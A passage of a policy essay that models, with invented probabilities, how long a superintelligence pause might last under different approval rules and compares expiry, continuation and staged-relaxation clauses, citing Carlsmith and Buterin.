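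If two blocs of countries must each pass the public test in the same year, again independently, the yearly chance of lifting the pause falls to 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.048. The mean wait rises to about 21 years, and 61% of such pauses would still be in place after ten years.

The results are very different if each test has to be passed only once. The pause then lasts more than ten years only if at least one test fails ten times in a row, which is unlikely.

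| | One public | Two blocs |
|---|---|---|
| All tests in the same year: mean wait | 8 years | 21 years |
| All tests in the same year: still standing after ten years | 28% | 61% |
| A test once met stays met: mean wait | 4 years | 5 years |
| A test once met stays met: still standing after ten years | 3% | 4% |

The choice between these two rules matters much more than adding a second bloc. With five blocs, the same-year rule gives a mean wait of about 326 years, but if a test once met stays met, only about 6% of pauses would outlast ten years. This difference should interest people who want the whole world's consent. Some signers supported the Statement because they thought everyone would share the risks of superintelligence while the United States and China kept most of the benefits. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform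 Ethereum, similarly calls it natural to think that something so important to prosperity should belong to all humanity, and that a small group in one country should not decide who becomes a second-class citizen.

Permanent passes can become outdated, however. Scientists might agree that current methods are safe, but a very different kind of system might appear five years later. People who said yes might change their minds after an accident. A compromise is to let each pass last three years, including the year it was reached. With one public, about 6% of pauses would then still be in place after ten years, compared with 28% under the same-year rule and 3% under permanent passes.

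Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. If the public trusted scientists enough to give its support whenever they agreed, the annual chance of ending the pause would be 0.3 instead of 0.12, and the mean wait would be a little over three years. But scientific agreement might alarm people, because it would mean superintelligence was about to arrive. In the worst case, the two tests would never be met together. The same two starting probabilities therefore allow any annual chance between 0 and 0.3.

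A pause that is hard to lift one year is also likely to be hard to lift the next. If half of all pauses had a 0.24 chance of ending each year and the other half could never end, the average chance in the first year would still be 0.12, but 53% of pauses would remain after ten years. A pause can never end if, as with California's nuclear law, its condition depends on something that isn't going to happen. The two blocs' decisions would also be linked. If one was preparing to resume, the other would feel pressure to approve as well, as in Carlsmith's example of the rival countries, so both might pass the public test in the same year because they were afraid of each other.

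We can't predict from this example how long a real pause would last. But it shows that when a rule requires several approvals at the same moment, lifting the pause can be unlikely even if each approval is fairly likely and nobody involved wants the pause to be permanent. The drafters could avoid this by specifying, in one sentence, how long each result counts.

### Three ways to write the clause

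A pause can end on a set date unless someone renews it, continue until someone lifts it, or loosen in steps while officials keep the power to reimpose it. Each option could include a public-buy-in condition, but the condition would serve a different purpose in each.

| | Expiry unless renewed | Continuation unless lifted | Staged relaxation with a power to halt again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | National legislatures | National legislatures, once a scientific panel and a public vote or assembly have approved | A regulator for each step, within limits that legislatures have set |
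| What is the threshold? | A majority to renew | Both tests, each counting for three years | Evidence that the next step is safe, and a new vote before the largest steps |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The pause ends | The pause stays | Development stays at the current step |
| What is the likeliest failure? | It ends before the systems are safe | It stays in law while secret or foreign work overtakes it | Approval becomes routine, and nobody uses the power to halt |

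Expiry is a sunset clause, and Finke's recommended treaty is a version of it. Carlsmith sees a further use for such clauses, which is to stop the body that enforces a pause from entrenching its own power. The danger is that the pause could end before the tests are met. Under the invented probabilities, there is a 53% chance that no year in the first five meets both tests, and a 17% chance that scientists are not satisfied in any of those years. The pause would end anyway unless legislators renewed it, and the industry would have a great deal of money to spend on stopping them. The only effect public opinion could have under this clause is to help prolong the pause.

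Continuation suits people who think a mistake would be irreversible, and the Statement on Superintelligence takes this form. It is the only one of the three clauses that makes public consent necessary, but it is also the most vulnerable to Carlsmith's problem with algorithms, because the pause may become unenforceable before it becomes unpopular. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring an annual report on whether the halt still works, separate from whether AI is safe. If inspectors found that they could no longer enforce the halt, legislators would have to choose openly between stronger enforcement and a controlled restart. Without the report, legislators could keep the law in place and pretend it still protected people.

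Carlsmith prefers something close to staged relaxation. His model is the responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards an AI company must have before it reaches each level of capability. Restraint would continue at every new level, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve the safety problem, followed by an unrestrained race. Small steps would also let people judge AI partly from experience, whereas a single vote on superintelligence would be about something they had never seen.

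The public's role is harder to define under this clause, because nobody can hold a referendum on every training run. Citizens or their representatives would instead have to approve the size of the steps, the evidence required and who can stop the process. Carlsmith wants officials to be able to adjust the safety standards, for instance if unapproved projects were catching up. That may be sensible, but it could leave people living under weaker standards than the ones they agreed to. Officials should therefore need a new public vote to lower the standards, but not to raise them.

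Much depends on whether governments could actually halt development again. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a forum post in favour of an early pause, argues that pausing once would greatly increase the chance of pausing again later. It also warns that nobody can stop development at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, because stopping takes time. Both points favour practising early. Governments could schedule a short halt before the first large step to find out whether inspectors can detect a violation and how long companies take to comply.

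The law should also let the regulator stop a system already running, a power Japanese governors lack over reactors. It would have to forbid companies from publishing the weights of any model the regulator might later want to withdraw, because a halt like the one on Fable works only while the model stays on controlled servers.
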